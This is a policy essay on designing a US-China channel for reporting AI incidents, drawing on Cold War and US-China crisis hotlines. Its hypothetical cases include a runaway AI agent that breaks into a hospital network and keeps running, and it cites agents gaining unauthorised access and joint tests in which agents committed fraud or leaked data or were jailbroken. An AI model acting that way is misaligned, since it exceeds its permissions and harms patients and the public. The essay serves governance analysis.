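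Asia Society gives reasons to doubt that diplomats are well placed to lead the talks. China's foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. In Washington, the dialogue grew out of trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Bessent. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his small staff would have to coordinate many other agencies. The State Department's arms control bureau would suit talks on strategic stability, but an arms-control approach may not work for the testing and release of commercial products.

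The two accounts of the CAC are harder to reconcile. Karson and Koh like it partly because a notification could reach technical people there without first going up the political chain. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to move quickly toward the top leadership. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a position in the Communist Party commission that oversees the CAC. Both accounts could be right if a warning reached an engineer and Cai's office on the same day. A short path to Xi would make it harder for officials to bury a serious report, but also harder to keep a small incident from escalating, since a message that an American engineer meant for another engineer might reach the Politburo.

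Karson and Koh want civilian hosts because military institutions may be especially vulnerable to political shocks, while Godek and Elmgren include military subgroups. A civilian channel would have to pass the command-network intrusion to somebody else, possibly with only minutes left to act. But a body with a military side might lose all its meetings in a dispute over Taiwan. Civilian status is weak protection against this. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied AI safety talks as a fellow at the research group GovAI, notes that after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change. On balance, separate military and civilian subgroups seem better, provided the two governments agree in advance that one can continue while the other is suspended.

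The proposals also differ in scope. Kelly and Beall put loss of control first. Asia Society would begin with misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and expects talks to reach loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario". Karson and Koh include loss of control but would exclude clearly hostile acts by states.

Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue on feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive talks. The leading topics on feasibility and value combined were AI help with weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk; they did not include loss of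 control.

Thirteen people found through one researcher's contacts and referrals can't settle the matter, and the former officials may be generalising from years of frustrating talks on other subjects. But Kimmel thinks specialists can discuss three of the four leading topics technically, and that the two governments' interests largely coincide on them. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two of these topics, with political cover from the leaders. A group on biosecurity could handle the test finding, but the hospital breach would need more than that.

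### The hospital breach, step by step

Suppose the United States and China have set up the channel that Karson and Koh propose, with the hosts they suggest. A hospital in China loses its network, and technicians there trace the traffic to servers in the United States. The company that runs the AI agent behind the traffic notices the problem at about the same time.

The company calls CAISI, the American government's main point of contact with AI developers. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company might not have called. Al-Sayed regards this as a limit of the nuclear precedent, because the nuclear centres pass on information about the states' own actions, whereas companies hold most of the facts about an AI incident.

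CAISI's specialists establish that the agent is still active. They give the State Department a short message listing the addresses the agent is using and a way to block it. The department sends it to the Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC, whose specialists cut the agent off from the hospital. So far the lower tier has worked as intended, and no minister has had to act.

Then B's officials ask whether American intelligence was involved. American officials cannot answer through the channel, because Karson and Koh exclude attribution from it. If the two governments had also created the coordinating group that Godek and Elmgren propose, the State Department could pass the question to the American representative there. The representative would get an answer from the intelligence agencies and give the assurance on the government's behalf.

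B might not believe it, since a guilty government would say the same. But by then B's specialists would have received and tested technical details that an attacker would have had good reason to withhold. This is a reason to let experts share the facts before senior officials talk to each other.

The agent is still running on servers in A and could break into another hospital. If its developer cannot or will not stop it, CAISI has no power to order a shutdown, so officials have to escalate the case to someone who does. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for decisions about advanced models. Officials would probably have to take the case to the White House to find out who could give the order. After the order, the specialists confirm that the agent has stopped, compare logs and, in the review, ask why the question of intent took as long as it did.

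### Bottlenecks and buried reports

The main objection to a tiered arrangement is that warnings have to pass through the people in the bottom tier. Those people may be overloaded, so a serious report waits behind trivial ones. They may also have reasons to keep a report quiet. Their agency may have tested the model and found nothing wrong, or it may depend on the goodwill of the company the report would embarrass. Outsiders would have trouble detecting that a warning had been withheld. Al-Sayed notes that some of this year's AI hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves.

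One remedy is a right to bypass the usual chain. IAPS suggested something similar within the United States when the Commerce Department proposed making AI developers report on their work. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary pathway for individual employees and third parties, so that the government would not depend on the company's own account. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also supports parallel routes, having found that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each have limitations when used alone. It also warns that inconsistent data are useless, so people who use different routes should still fill in the same form.

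Inside a government, a bypass would let any specialist who has assessed a case send it to a named person outside the chain, such as a duty officer on the leader's security staff, without fear of punishment. It would also produce more false alarms. In an invented example, a desk receives 200 reports a year, of which 4 are serious, and its one reviewer misses 10% of the serious cases and wrongly sends up 5% of the rest. About 10 trivial cases a year then reach the minister. If a second reviewer has the same error rates and an equal right to escalate, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance of missing a serious case falls from 10% to 1%, while the trivial cases rise to about 19. Most ministers would accept nine more false alarms a year for that. But two reviewers in the same office, afraid of the same boss, will tend to miss the same cases, so the second should work for a different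 agency.

The other government provides a further check. A contact in B who suspects that A's desk is holding back a report should be able to call A's coordinating group directly. B's officials can also escalate within their own government, regardless of what A's officials do. This helps with the hospital breach, where B knows a network is down and can ask about it, but not with the test finding if only A's laboratory and A's desk know about it.

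Automatic time limits reduce delay. If nobody has classified a report when the limit expires, it goes to the next tier by default. Officials could evade this by marking every report "minor" just before the deadline, so only a written reason with a name attached should prevent a report from moving up. The limit works better against neglect than dishonesty, because an official who wants to hide a report can quickly write a plausible reason.

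Sending the leader's staff a copy of every notification when it arrives, for information only, would make notifications even harder to bury. The staff could manage 200 a year, but this would partly defeat the purpose of having a lower tier. Aides may start to intervene, and the other side may read political meaning into routine messages. A weekly list with one line per case, including closed cases, would provide most of the benefit without disrupting the experts' work. Urgent cases would still need the time limit.

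All three remedies assume that the people at the top want to hear unwelcome news, but they may be the ones putting pressure on experts. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented an executive order. Neither episode involved hiding an incident from another country. But staff who had lived through both might hesitate to send up an unwelcome report, and a bypass wouldn't help because it would take the report to the people they were worried about.

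The best protection in that situation is for experts to notify their foreign counterparts before reporting the matter to their own political leaders, since a government can't easily suppress a warning that its rival has already read. For the same reason, leaders may refuse to give technical staff standing permission to send such warnings.

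## What can a single layer do, and where does it fall short?

A single-layer arrangement has no handovers between ranks, which is where warnings get lost or go out of date in a tiered one. Whoever receives a warning also decides what to do about it, so nobody has to judge whether it is grave enough to pass on. There is a serious argument for each of the three versions (experts only, leaders only, and one authorised office).

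### Experts only

Specialists from rival governments can make progress without either government giving anything up, and MacCarthy and Schonander base their proposal on this. Each side would describe how it tests models before release, how it red-teams them (has people attack them to find weaknesses) and how it keeps agents inside safe environments. Each would then adopt whatever it found useful. Since each side acts for its own reasons, neither can accuse the other of breaking a bargain. They call this approach "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

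The agenda would cover only three risks: AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. It would exclude export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to give up open-source models. This narrow scope matters because Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned, after Biden and Xi first agreed to talk about AI in 2023, that a dialogue without concrete shared problems could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances".

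Other analysts want to go further. McGuire has called for agreements that would constrain Chinese development and modestly limit American capabilities. Triolo imagined a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals went too far for the next phase of talks. Two months later the governments announced an incident channel, so Triolo's idea was less remote than MacCarthy and Schonander thought, although nobody has agreed on red lines.

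In their earlier article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy and Schonander cite American and Soviet specialists who worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and missile data. The precedent is slightly awkward because those specialists were working out how to verify arms control, the kind of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude from the dialogue.

A better precedent is the unofficial series between Brookings and Tsinghua. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams had agreed before the Geneva round that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also started a glossary that compares the two governments' published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" without imposing a common one. The nuclear principle became a statement of national policy only when Biden and Xi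 affirmed it months later in Lima. It is unknown how much the experts contributed to that.

### What the documents have in common

Specialists also need enough shared ground to fill their meetings. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers read the documents in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance approach under discussion. Two authors independently graded the overlap on each topic, then settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement alongside clear differences, and "weak" that most of the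 evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
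| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The strongest agreement is on fairly safe subjects. Dangerous capabilities fall in the middle band, partly because the two countries classify them differently. American documents focus on how much a model adds to someone's ability to build a weapon. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Disclosure, the sole purpose of an incident channel, shows weak overlap. However, the study mostly covers disclosure by companies and other private parties, and governments might find it easier to agree on what to tell each other.

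The American half of the comparison is dated because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The two halves also draw on different kinds of sources. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, so in places the study compares the White House with Alibaba and Tencent. The study also cautions that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would do the most good.

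Their recommendations give only limited support to an experts-only dialogue. The official dialogue would handle national-security testing and the spread of models to non-state actors, standards bodies would handle commercial product safety, an industry coalition would handle watermarking, and track 2 would handle newer ideas. Specialists could do most of this work, but in four separate forums with different mandates.

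### The network of institutes

Governments already run one experts-only network, although China is not a member. It brings together the AI safety institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) described the event as a technical working meeting, with the United States as first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

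Members have tested models together three times. The first exercise, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, showed that small differences in method can change a result. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, for which the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's rules.

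The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two models as agents on tasks that could lead them to commit fraud or leak private information. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These numbers are rough, since each combination of model and language had only 156 tasks and a single run. The AI systems that graded the answers also disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The United States is not among the nine listed participants.

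This kind of work would help with the test finding. If country A tells country B that a model gives dangerous biological advice and B's laboratory can't reproduce the result, somebody has to work out whether the settings, the translation or the grader caused the discrepancy.

But the institutes were studying methods, and their reports would be little use to a minister who wanted to act. Vij and colleagues name their two models without revealing which got which score, and Seah and colleagues identify theirs only by letter. The network can't order a company to change a product in any case. Its first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, makes recommendations to outside evaluators. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

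The China AI Safety and Development Association would be an awkward partner in such exercises because it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. They can probably get a warning to somebody important, but a set procedure would be more reliable than their personal connections.

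### The test cases with experts only

A milder version of the test finding has already occurred in real life. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-source model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. An American minister who raised this in Beijing would probably seem to be promoting American models. A specialist could send the test and let the Chinese side run it.

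Even that is delicate, because a prompt that proves a model is dangerous also elicits the dangerous answer. Canada's institute argues, in a post summarised by AISI, that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold such details. Deciding what to show a rival in private is harder still. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue helps Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities, and spoke of exploiting them. A Chinese engineer who read that might share less.

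In the hospital breach, specialists could block the agent but could not order a shutdown or vouch for A's intelligence services. They could not resolve the command-network intrusion on their own. They may be the first to understand what happened, but they have no agreed way to tell the person deciding whether to retaliate.

### Leaders only

Unlike the specialists in that last case, presidents can halt a military response, give an assurance on behalf of the whole state, and make rival ministries cooperate. An intelligence agency that ignores a testing centre's questions will usually answer the president's. A leader who knows very little can still gain time by telling the other side that nobody will retaliate until both governments have the facts. A warning sent directly to a leader also can't be held up by a nervous official lower down.

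The international AI summits offer some evidence of how well leaders follow through. The evidence is imperfect because the summits also involve ministers, executives and researchers, and nobody designed them to handle incidents.

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, brought together about 28 countries and the EU. The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, recognised that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) counts this report among the series' early achievements.

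Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* reports that 16 companies pledged to develop AI safely at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Governments signed a statement of intent on safety science and followed through when the network of institutes met six months later. China did not sign the intergovernmental statement, but Zhipu, a Chinese developer, joined the company pledges.

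In Paris in February 2025, 60 governments including China signed a broader statement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*. The statement's practical promises were an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that 88 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) left open whether the declaration's principles would ever become enforceable standards. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

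The number of countries roughly tripled, while the subject shifted from dangerous models towards inclusion and access. The products that lasted were the scientific report and the network, both of which leaders had handed to specialists. Inviting more senior guests would not fix the causes that Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) gives for the series' limited long-term impact: informal governance, agendas that each host sets afresh, and an improvised secretariat.

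The gaps between summits have also lengthened, from over six months to about nine and then a year. Trump and Xi have met more often, but an incident in early June 2026 would still have come more than three months before their next meeting. Leaders can telephone each other, and the current arrangement depends on similar contact. In mid-November the September channel was not yet operational, and communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But a call between presidents is never only about AI, and before Shenzhen, for example, Trump was expecting Xi to bring up a spying allegation.

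A leaders-only arrangement handles the test finding badly, mostly because a laboratory would have to persuade the president's staff that one test result was worth a call to Beijing. They would usually say no, and the finding would not be sent.

A leaders-only dialogue does better with the hospital breach, provided the president waits for some facts before responding. If A's president denies all involvement in the first hour and B then traces the agent to servers in A, the denial looks like a lie even if the president believed it. This form works best for the command-network intrusion, where a promise to wait matters a great deal while the leaders' staff find out what the intrusion is.

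### One authorised office

A permanently staffed centre might escape both problems. It would employ people who can read a log, keep them on duty at night, and let them speak for the state without asking anybody first. It would need wider powers than the nuclear centres in Washington and Moscow, because it would have to deal with private companies and stop things as well as report them. A government would have to delegate at least these:

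- permission to send, confirm and correct facts in the state's name;
- a right to demand answers from companies and from other agencies, including the armed forces and intelligence services, by a deadline;
- power to order a short suspension, for example making a company shut down an agent for 72 hours, after which the order lapses unless a minister renews it.

With all of these, the office could handle the test finding and most of the hospital breach by itself, far more than any other single-layer form could. It could receive B's call, find the company, stop the agent and report back within one shift.

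The second power is the hardest to put into practice. An intelligence service with something to hide would prefer the office not to know, because the office's staff can then sincerely deny everything. B's officials will understand this, so they may trust the office about server addresses but still discount what it says about whether A's spies were involved.

Neither government has an office like this ready. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that the American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's has almost $90 million. China has broad authority over its companies but divides it among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Beijing may also be reluctant to choose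 between them. Singer and colleagues explain that the safety association's network structure spared the government from having to "pick winners" among its institutions, but an authorised office would require it to do so.

More money would not let the office handle the command-network intrusion alone. The office can tell B that a company's runaway agent is responsible, but somebody in B has to decide whether to retaliate, and no government would leave that decision to a duty officer. A rule for when to wake the president adds a second layer. A company whose product is suspended by mistake would also want someone to appeal to. An authorised office can therefore settle a large share of cases alone, but a government that needs to cover all of them will end up adding a layer above it.

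### When one layer is enough

If incidents are rare, triage saves little time. A president's aides could read five reports a year in an afternoon, so a full hierarchy would be unnecessary. But the staff handling incidents would get almost no practice, so the work would suit an office that already has other duties. It is also unclear whether incidents will be rare. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That trigger might produce a few cases a year or a few a week, depending on how the governments word it.

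When trust is low, experts are better suited to regular dialogue, since the talks require no promises and do little harm if they fail. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust, and that more sensitive subjects could wait for later meetings. During an incident, low trust has nearly the opposite effect, because B wants a promise from somebody who can keep it, and the less B trusts A, the more senior that person has to be.

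The argument for a single layer is strongest when the other side would take any escalation as an accusation. Suppose that B's officials suspect an attack in 10 of every 100 cases, and that they escalate 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. When B's minister calls, A can work out that the chance B suspects an attack has risen from 10% to 8 in 17, or about 47%, so A hears an accusation before the minister has said anything. If one office handles every case, A can infer nothing from the caller's rank. Leaders-only contact also removes the signal, but then every message comes from a president, and even small matters look grave.

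A tiered arrangement can get much of the same benefit by escalating on harm alone, for instance whenever a hospital has been offline for six hours, whatever the suspected cause. Escalation would still hint at an attack, because real attacks probably do more damage than accidents. The authorised office avoids this signal until it meets a case it can't resolve. If it has handled every incident for three years and a president suddenly calls instead, the other side will assume the worst.

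## Have crisis lines between rival governments worked?

Rival governments have had crisis lines between their leaders, diplomats, navies and duty officers since 1963. The lines between Washington and Moscow have mostly carried the messages they were designed for, even when relations were bad. Those between Washington and Beijing have often failed in a crisis, though some of the best-known failures were delays rather than total silence.

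### The leaders' line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The two governments acted quickly afterwards (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Washington proposed a direct link in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and it opened on 30 August. A similar idea in 1958 had not led to a link.

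The 1963 hotline connected teletype machines, so the leaders wrote rather than spoke. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The Federation of American Scientists records that Washington wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

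Both sides used the line heavily during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, exchanging twenty messages. President Johnson tried to assure Moscow that he too wanted Israel to stop fighting. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that events in Syria did not match what Johnson was telling him, and on 10 June he threatened military action unless the war ended within hours. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller also cites research showing that messages on the line moved so much faster than normal diplomacy that the leaders failed to take account of an important meeting between their diplomats.

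Some later messages were meant to apply pressure rather than ease tension. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft one during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say the line has been used dozens of times and quote Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who called it "invaluable in major crises". Miller is more cautious, arguing that leaders can use it to send threats as readily as reassurance. Both views fit the record. The leaders could reach each other quickly whenever they chose to, which they could not do in 1962, but the outcome still depended on the content of their messages.

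### Navies and arms-control experts

In May 1972 the two countries signed a working-level arrangement, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft that had been harassing each other. According to FAS, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and sends information about incidents through its naval attaché in the other's capital. FAS also lists a yearly meeting to review how the agreement is working.

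The head of the US Navy considered postponing the 1980 review of the Incidents at Sea agreement, due in Moscow on 12 May. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. Cifrino warned that Moscow could call it a breach and demand a new negotiation, and pointed out that the review existed so that each side could complain about violations. The Americans went but turned down the lavish outings that usually came with the meeting, and their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

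John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that a pattern of harassment stopped when the Americans raised it at the annual meeting, and that the Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Warmer relations for much of that decade probably explain part of the decline. Still, the decline is among the best evidence that any such arrangement changed behaviour, because naval incidents happened often enough to count. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) confirms that the two navies were still holding their annual consultation in 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea.

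In 1972 Washington and Moscow also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations met in private to discuss compliance with the SALT agreements, the first limits on their long-range missiles and missile defences. Experts there could clear up ambiguities but could not settle the dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Americans began to challenge the radar in 1983, and Moscow did not admit that it was a violation until 1989. That admission was a political decision, which technical discussion in the commission could not have replaced.

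### The nuclear centres

In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, help manage them, and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. The centres that opened after the 1987 agreement only exchange information. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that some Americans blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan, while according to CIA reports from the talks, the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

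The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the defence ministry. American watch officers work eight-hour shifts and follow written procedures, and one of them must always be qualified in Russian, according to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Staff test the line every two hours.

In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also obtained its recent figures. Those for New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, were:

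| Year | Notifications from Russia | Notifications from the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Russia sent more notifications in 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, than in 2021. Notifications fell after Moscow suspended the treaty in February 2023. Time magazine reported that year that officials expected Russian notifications to drop below 10% of their 2019 level, although both sides were still staffing the line. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that by May 2026 the two countries had no arms control between them for the first time since 1972. Routine traffic therefore depends on an agreement that generates it, and without one, any officers still staffing the line will have much less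 to do.

The centre sent its best-known emergency message on 11 September 2001. American forces had moved to a higher state of alert, and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and say it was "not directed at Russia". Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day, and he offered help. The message removed one possible source of alarm, though Putin's friendliness suggests that the risk of a misunderstanding was already low.

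Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they would soon launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Radar operators saw an unexplained missile, Russia's strategic forces went on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller, formerly the State Department's top arms-control official, and Zhukov believe the notice would have arrived if Norway and Russia had sent it through the Russian centre. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, so the case supports choosing the right recipient for messages as much as it supports having a hotline.

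### Washington and Beijing, 1999 and 2001

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy on President Biden's National Security Council, said that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms" (quoted in Pacific Forum, 2022). Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in their proposal for an AI incident channel, write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, though the details are more complicated.

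The United States and China announced a presidential line in 1997 and set it up the next year. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Bill Clinton asked to speak to President Jiang Zemin and got no reply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). Jiang spoke to Boris Yeltsin over the line between Beijing and Moscow during the same period, so the obstacle was neither the equipment nor a general reluctance to talk by phone.

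That column appeared on 12 May. The next day the Chinese ambassador visited the White House to say that Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*. The two presidents spoke on the 14th, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). Beijing had kept Clinton waiting for about a week. The ministry also records that, in the meantime, Beijing suspended high-level military exchanges and the two countries' human rights dialogue, and postponed arms control talks.

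On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew members. Pacific Forum says that nobody used the presidential hotline and that Beijing answered no calls for 24 hours. People closer to the event describe a shorter delay. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, who was a senior State Department official for Asia in 2001, recalls that the Chinese foreign ministry received the American ambassador at 7 pm, almost 12 hours after the collision. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that the ministry called at about 9 pm. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2001 that he had needed almost half a day to find someone to talk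 to. The well-documented failure was therefore the embassy's unsuccessful calls to the ministry, not a failed call on the presidential hotline.

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. It was a Sunday, the foreign ministry had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre, and the Americans later heard that most senior leaders had been planting trees for Arbor Day. But Prueher also says that Chinese officials wanted to agree on a plan before they spoke to anyone.

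Reaching Chinese officials did not resolve the dispute either. The foreign ministry promised access to the crew, but military officers on Hainan delayed it until late on 3 April. When Jiang left for Latin America, Johnson says, "the whole process virtually stopped", because nobody at home had authority to settle the matter. The two sides eventually agreed on a letter of regret, and China released the crew after 11 days. Prueher made some headway through two men close to Jiang, one of whom ran the Bank of China. He had made a point of having tea with both of them before the crisis.

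### The Defense Telephone Link

The American and Chinese militaries have two arrangements of their own. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008, connects senior defence officials.

The 48 hours' notice that Elmgren and Koh say the link requires applies to ordinary calls. The two militaries agreed more detailed procedures in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), which allow either side to request a call without notice during a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and may offer a different official if the one requested is unavailable. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request. The procedures are voluntary, and even if both sides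 followed them, the defence chiefs might not speak until two days after an incident.

In Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link, says Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, they said they would call back once their leadership was ready, and then nothing happened. An adviser to the US Navy's chief remembers a call that "just rang" in March 2009, after Chinese vessels had surrounded an American surveillance ship. Officials on the two sides spoke about 24 hours later. Freeman and McFarland find no sign that either side used the link when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016.

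The crisis line between the United States and China worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders worried that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts passed this concern to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the line to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

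Beijing chose not to take calls from American defence leaders in 2022 and 2023. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his counterpart. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Austin requested a call within hours. China's defence ministry refused and said publicly that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". The Pentagon's annual China report also describes refused requests in both years, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

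Pelosi's visit also led China to suspend the maritime safety meetings. Kuramitsu (2024), in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, reports that Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in November 2023 to resume military contacts, and that defence officials from the two countries met at the Pentagon in January 2024. American and Soviet naval officers had met in 1980, under an agreement with a similar purpose, despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That meeting went ahead because Cifrino persuaded the Pentagon that attending was in America's interest, whereas Beijing treated attendance as a favour it could withdraw.

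### The cyber hotlines

Washington and Moscow agreed on a cyber hotline in 2013 and used the nuclear centres to exchange notifications about cyber incidents. The American centre also shares such notifications with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body, and first did so to report on the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, counting the Russian and OSCE ones together. Over the same six years, the centre handled about 12,900 notifications under New START.

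New START required notifications whenever certain things happened to a missile or a bomber. The cyber arrangement left more to judgement, and each government often suspected the other of being the attacker. Both conditions would apply to AI incidents, so the cyber figure may be the better guide to how often governments would use a voluntary AI channel.

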